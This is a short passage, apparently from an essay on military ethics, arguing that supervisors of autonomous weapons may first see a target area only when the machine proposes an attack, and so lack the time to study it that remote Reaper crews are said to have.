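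The argument that remote crews have time to get to know a target area may not apply at all to supervisors of autonomous weapons. A supervisor may see the place for the first time when the machine proposes an attack. The supervisor is as safe as a Reaper crew, but that safety doesn't give them extra time to look unless somebody makes the machine wait.
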